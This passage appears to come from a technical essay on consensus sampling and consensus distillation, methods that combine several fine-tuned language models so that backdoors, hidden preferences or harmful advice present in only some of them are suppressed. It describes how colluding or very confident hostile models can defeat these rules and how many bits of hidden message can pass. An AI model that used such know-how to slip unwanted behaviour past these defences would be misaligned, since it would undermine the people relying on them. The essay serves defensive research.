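With unlimited tries, consensus sampling never abstains and returns *y* with probability low(*y*)/*Z*, and its worst-case factor is 1/*Z*. Any other rule that never abstains must give some answer *y* a higher probability, because both rules' probabilities add up to 1. If *y* is the only unsafe answer and the safe models are the *s* models least likely to write it, their average risk is low(*y*), so the other rule multiplies that risk by more than 1/*Z*. Abstaining some of the time reduces the factor in proportion to how often the rule answers, so the argument extends to rules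 that abstain.

The result applies to rules that use only the probabilities of exact answers and must work even for the worst possible choice of safe models. A rule might do better if it counted two phrasings of the same fact as one answer, or if it used evidence about which models deserve more trust.

### How often the procedure abstains

A procedure that always abstains has no risk, so the risk theorem means little without a limit on abstention. Such a limit exists when more than half the models are safe and their answers overlap.

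Take *k* = 3 and *s* = 2 again, and suppose the two safe models have an overlap of 0.2. At least one safe model is among the two models that give *y* the lowest probabilities, so the smaller of the two safe models' probabilities is at most the second-smallest of all three. Since low(*y*) is at least half the second-smallest probability, it is also at least half the smaller safe one. Summing over all answers gives *Z* of at least 0.2/2 = 0.1. Each try then fails with probability at most 0.9, and all *R* tries fail with probability at most 0.9ᴿ.

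| Upper limit on | *R* = 20 | *R* = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | 12.2% | 0.5% |
| Risk, from the main theorem | 20ε | 50ε |
| Risk, using *Z* ≥ 0.1 as well | 8.8ε | 9.9ε |
| Hidden message | 4.4 bits | 5.7 bits |

Going from 20 tries to 50 nearly eliminates abstention and hardly changes the tighter risk limit, so extra tries are worthwhile when the overlap is reasonable. The user can't measure the safe models' overlap without knowing which models are safe, but can estimate *Z* by running the sampler repeatedly on the same prompt and counting how often a try succeeds.

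In general, the probability of abstention is at most (1 − Δ/*s*)ᴿ, where Δ is the largest overlap among any *k* − *s* + 1 of the safe models. This bound requires *s* to be more than half of *k*. With *s* = 1, for instance, the risk theorem still holds, but a single hostile model can make the procedure abstain every time.

Abstention also loses good answers that only one model would give. Kalai and colleagues accept this because a uniquely brilliant model could equally be the malicious one. They mention Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the American standards agency NIST approved and that turned out to contain a backdoor.

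### Why long answers are a problem

An overlap of 0.2 is optimistic for anything longer than a few words. The reason involves the Bhattacharyya coefficient, a measure of similarity between two distributions *p* and *q*:

BC = Σ_v √(*p*(*v*) *q*(*v*)).

It equals 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. The smaller of two positive numbers is never more than the square root of their product, so the overlap is never more than BC. And if the tokens of an answer are independent of one another, the BC for the whole answer is the product of the BCs for its tokens. The overlap of two models on a whole answer is then at most

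BC₁ × BC₂ × … × BCₙ.

Suppose that at every position there are two equally good words. One model picks the first word 60% of the time and the other picks it 40% of the time. Their overlap on one token is 0.8, and their Bhattacharyya coefficient is 2 × √0.24, or about 0.98. Over 500 tokens, their overlap is at most about 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or 0.00004.

If every pair among three models overlaps this little, *Z* is at most 0.00006 with *s* = 2. Fifty tries would then produce an answer at most 0.3% of the time. Reducing abstention to 1% would take about 77,000 tries, and the main theorem's limit on risk would grow to 77,000ε.

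A coefficient of 0.98 is not especially pessimistic. Vyas and colleagues trained two language models of 350 million parameters each on separate parts of a web corpus. They combined the models one token at a time, weighting each token by √(*q*₁*q*₂), and measured how far the combined distribution was from each model's own. The larger of the two divergences averaged 0.058. The two divergences add up to −2 log BC, so −log BC must average at least 0.029, and the typical coefficient is about 0.98 at most. For a pair of models with 125 million parameters, the same calculation gives about 0.94 at most. These models were trained from scratch. Models fine-tuned from a common base should agree more closely, but how often they would abstain has to be measured.

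Tokens in real text depend on one another, which helps preserve the overlap between models in long answers. Kalai and colleagues observe that a good language model tends to stick to the punctuation style it has already used in an answer. Suppose one model chooses between two styles with probabilities of 60% and 40%, another chooses with those probabilities reversed, and the two write identically from then on. Their overlap is 0.8 however long the answer is. If the models instead keep making separate choices, each with slightly different odds, the overlap shrinks toward zero as the answer gets longer.

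One consistent difference can also make the overlap very small. In the example of the company that bought jokes from two vendors, suppose each vendor's model uses its own opening, "Eagle:" or "Topaz:", 99.75% of the time. At most 0.25% of the second model's answers open with "Eagle:", and only 0.25% of the first model's answers open any other way. The overlap is therefore at most 0.5%, even if the models agree perfectly on everything after the opening. With *s* = 1, 50 tries would return an answer at most 22% of the time. Whole-answer consensus can reject an answer because of its opening, but it can't remove the opening and keep the rest.

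Kalai and colleagues suggest several ways to increase overlap, mostly as directions for future work. A small model that is too weak to hide anything sophisticated could write the answers, while larger models supply short hints or check the result. All the models would then be close to one common distribution. Another option is to multiply the chance of acceptance by 2ᴸ, capped at 1. This reduces abstention, but it raises the limit on risk by the same factor and lets through up to *L* more bits of a hidden message. With *L* = 10 and 50 tries, the risk limit becomes 51,200ε. This is still negligible for a flaw with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but for one that appears once in 10,000 answers the limit exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

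### A version that always answers

Abstention can make a system unusable. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. The paper also claims that the original consensus sampling is highly vulnerable when bad models collude.

Bad models can collude to make the procedure less likely to accept a good answer by giving it a very low probability, which reduces low(*y*). In the worked example, moving all of model 3's probability to C reduces *Z* from 0.405 to 0.355 and raises C's share of the answers from 2.5% to 2.8%. The main theorem still holds because it allows for any behaviour by the bad models. Collusion can make the procedure abstain more and make a larger share of the remaining answers unsafe, but it cannot push the risk per prompt above *R*ε.

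Reliable Consensus Sampling begins with the same *R* tries but records the rejected answers. If every try fails, a "trace phase" shortlists the *s* rejected answers that had the highest chances of acceptance, or all *R* if *R* is smaller than *s*. For each shortlisted answer, it adds up the *n* − *s* largest probabilities that the *n* models gave it. It then returns the answer with the highest total.

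Ignoring the smallest probabilities makes sense if the bad models suppress good answers, but it is dangerous if they promote a bad one. With the three models in the worked example and *R* = 2, the shortlist keeps both rejected answers. The largest probability is 0.60 for A, 0.69 for B and 0.90 for C, so the trace phase returns C whenever C is on the list. Overall, the method returns C 28% of the time, compared with 1.6% for consensus sampling with the same two tries and 31% for picking a model at random.

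In Cui and colleagues' experiments, the new method looks much better than the original. They based the safe models' probabilities on the outputs of three Qwen models on two sets of harmful requests, and simulated the unsafe models by altering those probabilities. The "safe rate", the share of runs that ended with a safe model's answer, rose on average from 12.6% to 77.4%, with similar running times. The table adds the share that ended with an unsafe model's answer, which is what remains after safe answers and abstentions.

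| Setting | Original: safe model | Original: abstained | Original: unsafe model | New: safe model | New: unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | 20.39% | 71.79% | 7.82% | 82.88% | 17.12% |
| Half unsafe | 15.83% | 72.52% | 11.65% | 81.49% | 18.51% |
| Collusion | 1.45% | 82.95% | 15.60% | 67.90% | 32.10% |

The new method returned answers from unsafe models more often in all three settings, and about twice as often in two of them. Most of the gain in the safe rate comes from answering where the original method abstained. The measure is also questionable because it records which model wrote an answer, not whether the answer was harmful. An unsafe model can write a harmless answer that the safe models would readily have given, and consensus sampling should accept it.

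Cui and colleagues add a feedback step that drops suspect models from later draws on similar prompts. It identified unsafe models with around 90% accuracy. But someone has to establish afterwards that an answer was unsafe, which is hard for the undetectable flaws that motivated consensus sampling.

The proof that the new method is safe has a serious gap. It limits the risk to

*R* × ε + (1 − *Z*)ᴿ × ρ,

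where ρ is the probability that the trace phase returns an unsafe answer. Cui and colleagues argue that (1 − *Z*)ᴿ is negligible because *Z* is above zero and *R* grows with a security parameter. In cryptography, "negligible" means shrinking faster than one over any power of that parameter. For this to follow, *Z* can't itself become tiny, and in long answers it may well be. With *Z* = 0.00006 and 50 tries, (1 − *Z*)ᴿ is 99.7%.

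Raising *R*, the number of tries, doesn't solve the problem, because the final limit of *n* × ε plus a negligible amount also requires *R* to be no larger than *n*, the number of models. With three models, even at the favorable *Z* of 0.1, all three allowed tries would fail 73% of the time. Reducing that to 1% would take 44 tries, and so at least 44 models.

The paper's own measurements show the problem too. The new method enters the trace phase exactly when the original would have abstained, and the original abstained in 72% of runs with an unsafe minority. So in the setting the proof covers, the supposedly negligible term was about 0.72 × ρ. The optimality result of Kalai and colleagues also rules out a general fix, because a rule that always answers cannot guarantee a factor lower than 1/*Z*, which is nearly 17,000 when *Z* is 0.00006.

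## How can agreement be required one token at a time?

A consensus method can also compare the models' predictions before each token, instead of comparing finished answers. If the models disagree only about the opening of an answer, the method can drop the opening and keep the rest. Narang and colleagues use this idea in a training procedure called Multi-Source Consensus Distillation, which produces a single ordinary model.

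### Rewriting the training answers

The procedure needs one dataset from each source and has three stages:

1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each dataset. These copies are the teachers.
2. Take every prompt in the datasets, throw away the supplier's answer, and generate a new answer from the teachers' combined predictions.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model, the student, on the prompts and the new answers.

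The filtering happens in the second stage, where every teacher receives the same prompt and partial answer. A fixed rule combines their next-token probabilities into one distribution, and the software draws the next token from it.

In the joke example, one teacher gives a high probability to starting the answer with "Eagle:" and the other to starting it with "Topaz:". Suppose the rule rejects both and the software draws an ordinary word such as "Plants". Both teachers now have to continue from "Plants", even though neither was likely to start that way and neither was fine-tuned on answers that do. If both continue roughly as the base model would, their predictions agree and the answer proceeds normally. Near the end, both give "Joke:" a high probability, so the answer still includes the joke. The rule has to work at every position, though, so if the Eagle teacher's probability for "Eagle:"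 jumps again on the second line, the rule has to suppress it again.

The procedure keeps all the prompts, including those from a hostile supplier, and a prompt that occurs twice gets two new answers.

A company could skip the third stage and use the combined teachers directly, but it would have to run every teacher for every token its users receive. The student needs only one model evaluation per token. It also starts from the base model's weights, so unlike a merged model, it doesn't directly inherit any teacher's weight changes. But it learns to imitate the distribution the rule produced, including the rule's mistakes.

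### Why averaging is not agreement

The simplest way to combine predictions is to average them. Averages also come out of a standard defence, in which a developer trains one student on the pooled data and adds a penalty for straying from any of the teachers. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ_v *p*(*v*) log(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)),

which is zero when *p* and *q* are identical and generally changes if they swap places. Narang and colleagues set the pooled data aside and work out what the penalty alone would produce at one position, with two teachers π_A and π_B and a student *p*.

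If the penalty is KL(π_A ‖ *p*) + KL(π_B ‖ *p*), the only term that depends on the student *p* is −Σ_v (π_A(*v*) + π_B(*v*)) log *p*(*v*). This is the loss for fitting samples drawn equally from both teachers, and the arithmetic mean, (π_A + π_B)/2, minimises it.

With the order reversed, the penalty KL(*p* ‖ π_A) + KL(*p* ‖ π_B) can be rewritten as

2 KL(*p* ‖ √(π_A π_B)/*G*) − 2 log *G*, where *G* = Σ_v √(π_A(*v*) π_B(*v*)).

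The second term is fixed, and the first is zero when *p* equals √(π_A π_B)/*G*, the normalized geometric mean. *G* is the Bhattacharyya coefficient of the two teachers, so it is at most 1.

Suppose teacher A multiplies a token's base probability by 1 + *d*, and teacher B leaves it unchanged. The arithmetic mean multiplies it by 1 + *d*/2. The geometric mean multiplies it by √(1 + *d*)/*G*, which is at least √(1 + *d*). If the base probability is 1% and teacher A raises it to 50%, then *d* is 49, and the student's probability is 25.5% with the arithmetic mean and at least 7.1% with the geometric mean. Both means therefore keep a good part of an increase that only one teacher supported.

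Adding teachers shrinks the increase but doesn't remove it, because with *m* teachers the arithmetic mean still multiplies the token's probability by 1 + *d*/*m*. The pooled data could push the probability back down, but as Narang and colleagues point out, poisoned examples can also reach the student through that data.

### Two rules based on agreement

The minimum rule gives each token the smallest probability that any teacher gives it:

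*s*(*v*) = minᵢ πᵢ(*v*).

These raw scores usually add up to less than 1, so the rule divides them by their sum, *Z* = Σ_v *s*(*v*). This is the copyright rule from whole-answer consensus, applied to a single token. *Z* is the teachers' overlap at that position.

The base-relative minimum rule looks for agreement about what fine-tuning changed. Two teachers may both give a token a high probability only because the base model already did, in which case their agreement isn't evidence that the suppliers taught anything. Let Δᵢ(*v*) = πᵢ(*v*) − π₀(*v*) be teacher *i*'s change. The raw score is

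- π₀(*v*) plus the smallest increase, if every teacher raised the token;
- π₀(*v*) minus the smallest decrease, if every teacher lowered it;
- π₀(*v*) in every other case.

The rule then divides by the sum of the scores, as before.

In one experiment, on medical advice, Narang and colleagues define the changes as differences in log-probability instead. This doesn't change the scores, because on either scale, adding the smallest increase to the base value gives the smallest teacher probability, and subtracting the smallest decrease gives the largest.

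With two teachers, the score is the median of the base model's probability and the two teachers' probabilities. With *m* teachers, it is the median of their *m* probabilities and *m* − 1 copies of the base model's. The score therefore differs from the base model's probability only if every teacher raises that probability or every teacher lowers it.

Narang and colleagues construct two examples with a three-token vocabulary, each favouring a different rule. In the one that favours the minimum rule, both teachers raise token *a* and disagree about the other two.

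| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Teacher 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Teacher 2 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Minimum: raw score | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum: final probability | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Base-relative: raw score | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Base-relative: final probability | 0.297 | 0.234 | 0.469 |

Only *a* has any probability under both teachers, so the minimum rule always chooses it. The base-relative rule keeps the smaller of the two teachers' increases to *a*, which are 0.40 and 0.28. For each of *b* and *c*, one teacher raised the probability and the other lowered it, so both tokens keep their base scores. The scores now add up to 1.28, and dividing by this total reduces *a* to 0.297, below what either teacher gave it. If *a* is the skill the buyer paid for, the base-relative rule has lost much of it. The rule also makes *c* the most likely token, although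 teacher 1 gives *c* no probability.

In the other example, the teachers move every token in opposite directions.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Teacher 1 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Teacher 2 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Minimum: raw score | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Minimum: final probability | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Base-relative: final probability | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

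The base-relative rule finds no shared change, so it returns exactly the base distribution and undoes teacher 1's large increase in *b*. The minimum rule leaves *b* tied for most likely and cuts *c*, the base model's most likely token, from 0.60 to 0.23.

Both rules require every teacher to agree on the exact token. Narang and colleagues also propose a quorum, which requires only some of the teachers to agree, and semantic smoothing, which lets different wordings count as agreement.

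### Can one teacher block a token?

Narang and colleagues criticise the averages for lacking a veto over changes that only one source supports. The minimum rule provides one for raw scores, because no token can score higher than its probability under a teacher that left it alone. They claim this only for raw scores, since normalizing can raise a token's probability above that limit. In the second example, the scores add up to just 0.13, so normalizing multiplies each of them by about 7.7. Teacher 2 gives *b* a probability of 0.05, but it ends at 0.38. Token *a* also ends at 0.38, though neither teacher gives it more than 0.15.

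The factor 1/*Z* is small where the teachers mostly agree. With an overlap of 0.9, a token's final probability is at most 11% higher than the lowest probability any teacher gives it. But a strong unwanted habit reduces the overlap, because a teacher that puts nearly all its probability on a private token has almost none left for the tokens it shares with the others.

Suppose teacher 1 gives its private token a probability of 1 − η, and teacher 2 gives the same token a much smaller probability, ε. The token's raw score is ε. All the other raw scores together are at most η, because that is all teacher 1 has left for them. The token's final probability is therefore at least

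ε/(ε + η).

If η is smaller than ε, the private token wins, however low its probability under teacher 2. The next table gives the calculation for a token with a probability of 1% under both the base model and teacher 2. Teacher 1 raises that probability and lowers those of all other tokens in proportion.

| Teacher 1's probability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Base-relative minimum |
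|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25.5% | 9.1% | 2.0% | 1% |
| 99% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 50.5% | 76.1% | 90.9% | 1% |

The minimum rule works as intended against a moderately confident teacher, but against a very confident one it does worse than the plain average it was meant to improve on. As with weight averaging, longer training can move a teacher from the first case to the second without the change showing up when that teacher is tested alone.

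The base-relative rule stays at 1% throughout, because teacher 2 didn't change anything, but it has its own weakness. Suppose the base model gives "Eagle:" and "Topaz:" 1% each. The Eagle teacher raises "Eagle:" to 99%, the Topaz teacher raises "Topaz:" to 99%, and each shrinks everything else in proportion. Both teachers have now lowered the ordinary openings from a combined 98% to about 1%. The rule treats this as a shared change and keeps it, but returns the two disputed openings to their base scores of 1%. After normalizing, "Eagle:" and "Topaz:" have about a third each, and all the ordinary openings together have the remaining third. The minimum rule handles this case correctly by returning the base distribution, with 1% for each disputed opening.

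These failures depend on the unwanted token already having some probability. If the base model would open with "Eagle:" one time in a million, the base-relative rule gives that opening a probability of only about 0.01% in the same situation. Both rules therefore handle odd markers easily, but have more difficulty with behaviours the base model sometimes shows, such as naming a particular animal or giving careless advice.

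Narang and colleagues recommend the minimum rule when keeping the benefit matters most, and the base-relative rule when suppressing side effects matters most and the base model is an acceptable fallback. That seems a reasonable default, but it can favor the wrong rule when two confident teachers each have a different private habit.

Normalizing the minimum rule differently would not fix it. The optimality result for whole answers also applies to single tokens, so a rule that always returns a token cannot guarantee a factor below the minimum rule's 1/*Z*. The only way to guarantee a lower factor is to return no token when the overlap is small. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states the same fact in terms of distance. The arithmetic and geometric means each minimise one of the two KL penalties, while the minimum minimises the worst-case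 log ratio between the combined distribution and any one model.

The minimum rule normally does not abstain, because a language model gives every token in its vocabulary at least a tiny probability. But if the company can reach the teachers only through a commercial interface, it may not see all of these probabilities. The interface for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, an older OpenAI model, returns only the five most likely tokens. If the teachers' lists have no token in common, every known score is zero and the rule has to abstain.

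### How the factor grows over a whole answer

Narang and colleagues do not work out what normalization means for a complete answer. The derivation below does so by adapting the argument that Vyas and colleagues made for whole-answer consensus.

Let *Z*ₜ be the sum of the raw scores at position *t*. The minimum rule writes the answer *y*, which has *n* tokens, with probability

*P*(*y*) = ∏ₜ minᵢ πᵢ(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) / *Z*ₜ.

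At every position, the minimum is at most the probability under any particular teacher. Multiplying over all positions, the product of the minimums is at most the probability that this teacher gives to the whole answer. This is true of every teacher, so

*P*(*y*) ≤ minᵢ πᵢ(*y*) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₙ).

The token rule divides by a sum *Z*ₜ at every position, and these factors multiply, whereas whole-answer consensus divides only once. If every *Z*ₜ is 0.9, the factor for an answer of 100 tokens is 1/0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 38,000. If the safest teacher produces some harmful answer of that length once in 100,000 tries, the upper limit on the combined teachers' probability of producing it is then 38%. With sums of 0.99, the factor is 2.7 for 100 tokens but about 150 for 500 tokens.

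Kalai and colleagues could set their factor in advance to the number of tries because their procedure can abstain. The token rule always answers, so its factor depends on the length of the answer and how much the teachers disagree at each token. A hostile teacher can increase this factor at will by assigning high probability to its own tokens.

Measurements by Vyas and colleagues suggest how large the factor can get. They applied the minimum rule token by token to their small language models and found that −log₂ *Z*ₜ averaged 0.228 bits for the 350-million-parameter models and 0.508 bits for the 125-million-parameter models. At 0.228 bits per token, the factor for 100 tokens is 2²²·⁸, or about 7 million. Teachers with a common base model should overlap more.

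A large factor may still be harmless for copying, as it was with pictures. Vyas and colleagues observe that the larger models' predictions had an average entropy of about 3.2 bits per token, so the probability of writing one particular text by chance falls much faster with length than the factor rises. By that reasoning, the risk of copying a passage falls as the passage gets longer. The argument doesn't apply to faults that many different answers share, such as insecure code, because a longer program is no less likely to be insecure.

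Even for copying, the reasoning assumes that the overlap stays near its average, and this may not hold in a memorised passage. Suppose teacher 1 has memorised a 20-token sentence and gives each of its tokens a probability of 99.9%, while teacher 2 gives each 1%. Teacher 2 would write the whole sentence with probability 10⁻⁴⁰, so whole-answer consensus would almost never return it. Under the minimum rule, each token has a probability of at least 90.9%, so the whole sentence appears at least about 15% of the time.

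Researchers have seen something similar with the geometric mean, which Vyas and colleagues proposed as an alternative to the minimum. *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) tracked the text's probability under each of two models during generation. When the geometric mean combined the models one token at a time, the text was clearly more probable under one of them, which suggests that this model was drawing on memorised training examples. *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) calls the token-by-token version ineffective for copyright protection. Both papers propose adjusting how much each model counts as the text grows, so that the model that has dominated so far has less influence on the next token.

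Chan and colleagues show that combining models token by token can also distort ordinary text. They gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the two sets of probabilities to find endings that suit both. Multiplying at each token favoured bland endings such as "a great guy", because "a" is a likely next word after either prompt. Multiplying the probabilities of complete endings favoured "Carl Sagan". They also scored 200 endings under a prompt asking for someone who was both a physicist and an author. The correlation with these scores was 0.958 for the complete endings and 0.090 for the token-by-token version. This is a single toy example with an old model, and it multiplies probabilities instead of taking the minimum. But taking the minimum has the same problem, because an early word can look safe when the models agree on it, even if they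 agree on nothing that could follow.

Their remedy is sequential Monte Carlo, which writes several partial answers in parallel and gives each a weight that corrects for the difference between the token-by-token rule and the models' probabilities for the entire text so far. From time to time, the algorithm drops partial answers with low weights and duplicates those with high weights. With enough partial answers, the results approach the whole-answer distribution. Chan and colleagues mostly used ten, and tested the method for accuracy on tasks such as mathematics problems and database queries, not for removing unwanted behaviour. Consensus distillation would need the extra computation only while rewriting the training answers, and running the student would take no more computation than before.

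A simpler safeguard follows from the inequality. The software computes every *Z*ₜ as it writes, so it can keep a running product and discard any answer for which the product falls below a chosen limit, say 1/1,000. For a single attempt, the probability of returning any given answer is then at most 1,000 times the lowest probability that any teacher assigns to it. This restores a fixed factor but also brings back abstention, which matters less here than in a live assistant because a discarded answer only means one fewer training example. The limit would apply to the rewritten answers but not to the student, a newly fine-tuned model that can generalise from them in ways that no bound on the teachers covers.

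## Has consensus separated wanted from unwanted behaviour in experiments?

In theory, the same token rule can suppress or amplify a habit the teachers don't share, depending on how confident they are. Narang and colleagues tested the token rules on a visible habit, a hidden preference and harmful advice, and compared them with training one model on all the data, averaging the teachers' adapters, and whole-answer consensus. The token rules mostly kept the wanted behaviour and removed nearly all of the unwanted behaviour, but in one experiment the student did clearly worse than its teachers.

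### Visible openings and hidden preferences

The easiest test was the joke example, with Qwen3-8B as the base model and one teacher for each vendor. Narang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 32 new prompts. Under the minimum rule, 305 of the 320 answers ended with a joke line. For the student, trained on 2,000 answers written under that rule, 301 did. Neither opened any answer with "Eagle:" or "Topaz:", so the true rate of these openings is probably below 1%. Pooled training and merging also kept the joke, but kept more of the openings.

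Whole-answer consensus abstained on all 64 requests, with up to 64 tries at each. This fits the overlap calculation for two teachers that nearly always begin their answers differently.

For the hidden preference, each dataset combined joke examples with filtered number sequences. The base model wrote the sequences while instructed to prefer pandas for one dataset and eagles for the other. This setup recreates the subliminal learning that Cloud and colleagues discovered. Narang and colleagues then asked ten questions about favourite animals, repeating them for a total of roughly 2,000 queries per animal.

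| Share of answers naming the animal | Base model | Combined teachers (base-relative rule) | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 4.60% | 4.30% | 5.15% |
| Eagle | 19.83% | 21.39% | 19.56% |

They measure any remaining preference as the rise above the base model's rate, added up over the two animals, with any fall counted as zero. The total is 1.56 percentage points for the combined teachers and 0.55 for the student. Chance alone would produce figures about this large in samples of this size, so neither is clear evidence of a remaining preference, and the student's lower figure doesn't show that distillation removed anything extra. The joke line appeared in 88.30% of the combined teachers' 6,400 answers and 86.17% of the student's 6,400.

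In this test, whole-answer consensus rarely abstained, but it kept more of the animal preference than the base-relative rule did. Abstention was probably low because the animal questions ask for very short answers, and overlap between models shrinks as answers get longer.

### Bad medical advice alongside a useful skill

A joke line is a poor stand-in for a commercially useful capability, so Narang and colleagues ran a test with MASSIVE, a public dataset of short requests to a voice assistant. The model has to identify the user's intent and pick out details such as a time or place. They fine-tuned six teachers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all on the same 1,122 MASSIVE examples and 7,049 medical questions. The medical answers used for training were harmful for three teachers and benign for the other three.

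Each bad teacher gave bad advice in 39 to 46 of 80 test answers, each benign teacher in 2 to 5, and the base model in 1. All six teachers named the right intent for 85% to 87% of 360 held-out requests, compared with 66% for the base model.

The researchers then formed three panels of four teachers, with one, two or three bad ones. The table shows how many of the 80 requests got bad medical answers.

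| Method | 1 bad, 3 benign | 2 bad, 2 benign | 3 bad, 1 benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 17 | 19 | 34 |
| Merged adapters | 5 | 19 | 29 |
| Minimum rule | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| Base-relative minimum rule | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Student of the base-relative rule | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Whole-answer consensus (*s* = 1) | 0, with 78 abstentions | 0, with 79 abstentions | 0, with 79 abstentions |

Every method except whole-answer consensus kept intent accuracy between 85% and 88%. Whole-answer consensus scored 78% to 80%, mainly because it abstained on about a tenth of the requests.

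The base-relative rule has a large advantage over merging adapters when most teachers are bad. With three bad teachers, its rate of bad advice was 32.5 percentage points lower (95% interval 18.75 to 47.5). With one bad teacher, the two methods gave bad advice 3 and 5 times, which is no real difference. A company that expects at most one flawed source in four might therefore do nearly as well by averaging adapters, which takes much less compute.

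The harm also spread less to other subjects under the base-relative rule. Of 320 answers to broader questions, 3 to 5 per panel were misaligned, compared with 12 to 34 for pooled training and merging.

### Why one benign teacher can be enough

A consensus method can work even when three of four teachers give bad advice, because the base-relative rule keeps a change only if all four teachers share it.

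Suppose the base model gives dangerous continuations a combined probability of 2% at some point in an answer. Three bad teachers raise this to 60%, and the benign teacher leaves it at 2%. The average of the four is 45.5%. The base-relative rule keeps the base model's 2% because the change is not unanimous. If the benign teacher had raised the probability to 3%, the raw score could rise to at most 3%.

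The minimum rule gives the dangerous continuations a raw score of 2% and the safe ones 40%, because the bad teachers assign only 40% to safe continuations. After normalizing, the dangerous continuations have 4.8%. If the bad teachers assigned 99% to dangerous continuations instead of 60%, that share would rise to 67%. This may be why the minimum rule produced bad advice in 13 of 80 answers, compared with 3 for the base-relative rule.

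Two features of the experiment helped the base-relative rule. First, the base model was already a well-behaved assistant, so returning to its predictions was safe. If the company had bought the medical data because the base model gave poor medical advice, a single teacher that failed to improve would have blocked the improvement in the others. Second, all the teachers trained on the same MASSIVE examples, so the useful skill had unanimous support. Even in the worst panel, more sources taught the skill (four) than the harm (three).

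The skill and the harm also appeared on different prompts, so the rule could follow the teachers on assistant requests and the base model on medical questions without having to separate skill from harm within one answer.

### Abstentions need their own column

Another experiment did combine the benefit and the harm in the same answers. Narang and colleagues mixed joke examples into bad medical data and split the result into five parts of 1,762 examples each. They added a sixth part of the same size with benign medical advice, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on each part to produce six teachers. They tested each method on 320 medical requests (16 questions, asked 20 times each) and 320 requests on other subjects.

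| Method | Bad medical answers | Medical answers ending in a joke | Medical abstentions | Misaligned answers on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Pooled training | 28 | 280 | 0 | 8 |
| Merged adapters | 43 | 268 | 0 | 19 |
| Minimum rule | 22 | 257 | 0 | 5 |
| Base-relative minimum rule | 5 | 251 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole-answer consensus | 2 | 81 | 231 | 0, with 223 abstentions |

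Whole-answer consensus gave the fewest bad medical answers, 2 across 320 requests. But it returned only 89 answers, so 2.2% of those were bad, compared with 1.6% under the base-relative rule.

Dividing by the answers returned can also mislead, because it leaves out abstentions. Whole-answer consensus kept the joke in 91% of the answers it returned, better than the base-relative rule's 78%, but a user asking for medical advice would have received an answer with a joke only a quarter of the time. The method also determines which requests get an answer, and those may be the easy ones. A fair comparison therefore needs the numbers of bad answers, good answers and abstentions.

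The abstentions also depend on *s*, the number of models assumed to be safe, which Narang and colleagues set to 1 in most of these runs. They also tried *s* = 3 on the MASSIVE panel with three benign teachers. Whole-answer consensus then answered 78 of the 80 medical requests, with one bad answer, and named the right intent 87% of the time. These results are at least as good as those of any token rule on the same panel.

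The formula from Kalai and colleagues explains the jump. With four models and *s* = 3, the acceptance test averages the three smallest probabilities, which include the second-largest of the four. If two teachers give an answer the same probability and the other two give it almost none, the procedure accepts it two-thirds of the time, so agreement between any two teachers is nearly enough. The three benign teachers agreed easily because they had trained on the same data. Two bad teachers could get a harmful answer through in the same way, and the researchers report no run with *s* = 3 on the panels where that could have happened.

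### When the student did worse than its teachers

Narang and colleagues state in their abstract that distillation closely preserves the rates of wanted and unwanted behaviour. Their results support this for the prefixes, the animal preferences and the MASSIVE panels, but not for the experiment with five bad teachers and one benign one.

The student in that experiment gave 12 bad medical answers out of 320, compared with 5 from the combined teachers it learned from. It ended 203 medical answers with a joke, compared with the teachers' 251, and 131 answers on other subjects, compared with their 159. Only 277 of its 320 medical answers reached the coherence threshold. On other subjects, however, it gave 1 misaligned answer, while the teachers gave 2.

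The rise from 5 to 12 could be chance, since the difference is less than twice its standard error even if every answer counts as independent. The loss of 48 jokes is too large to be chance. Narang and colleagues caution that the two evaluations used somewhat different software and versions of the models and judge, so distillation may not account for the whole gap.

If the rise in bad advice is real, subliminal learning may explain it. The student shares a base model with teachers that had learned to give harmful advice, and it trained on text those teachers helped to write. But the test with pandas and eagles, which was meant to detect this kind of transfer, showed no measurable transfer, and an ordinary loss of quality could also explain the rise. The student still gave fewer than half as many bad answers as the model trained on the pooled data, but it also kept fewer of the jokes (203 against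 280).

A company using this method should therefore test the finished student, not just the combined teachers.

### Prompted models behind a commercial interface

Narang and colleagues also tried the token rules on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and on Kimi K2.6, a much newer model from Moonshot AI. They couldn't fine-tune either, so they created the "teachers" with system prompts. Both prompts asked for a closing joke, but one added a slight preference for pandas and the other a slight preference for eagles. They gave each version 16 general requests, five times each, to count the jokes, and asked it ten questions about favourite animals, 20 times each.

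| Model and method | Completed answers with a joke | Excess animal preference, in points | Abstentions on 200 animal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, panda prompt alone | 80 of 80 | 74.5 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5, eagle prompt alone | 78 of 80 | 64.0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5, minimum rule | 79 of 79 | 1.4 | 61 |
| GPT-3.5, base-relative rule | 76 of 80 | 2.3 | 20 |
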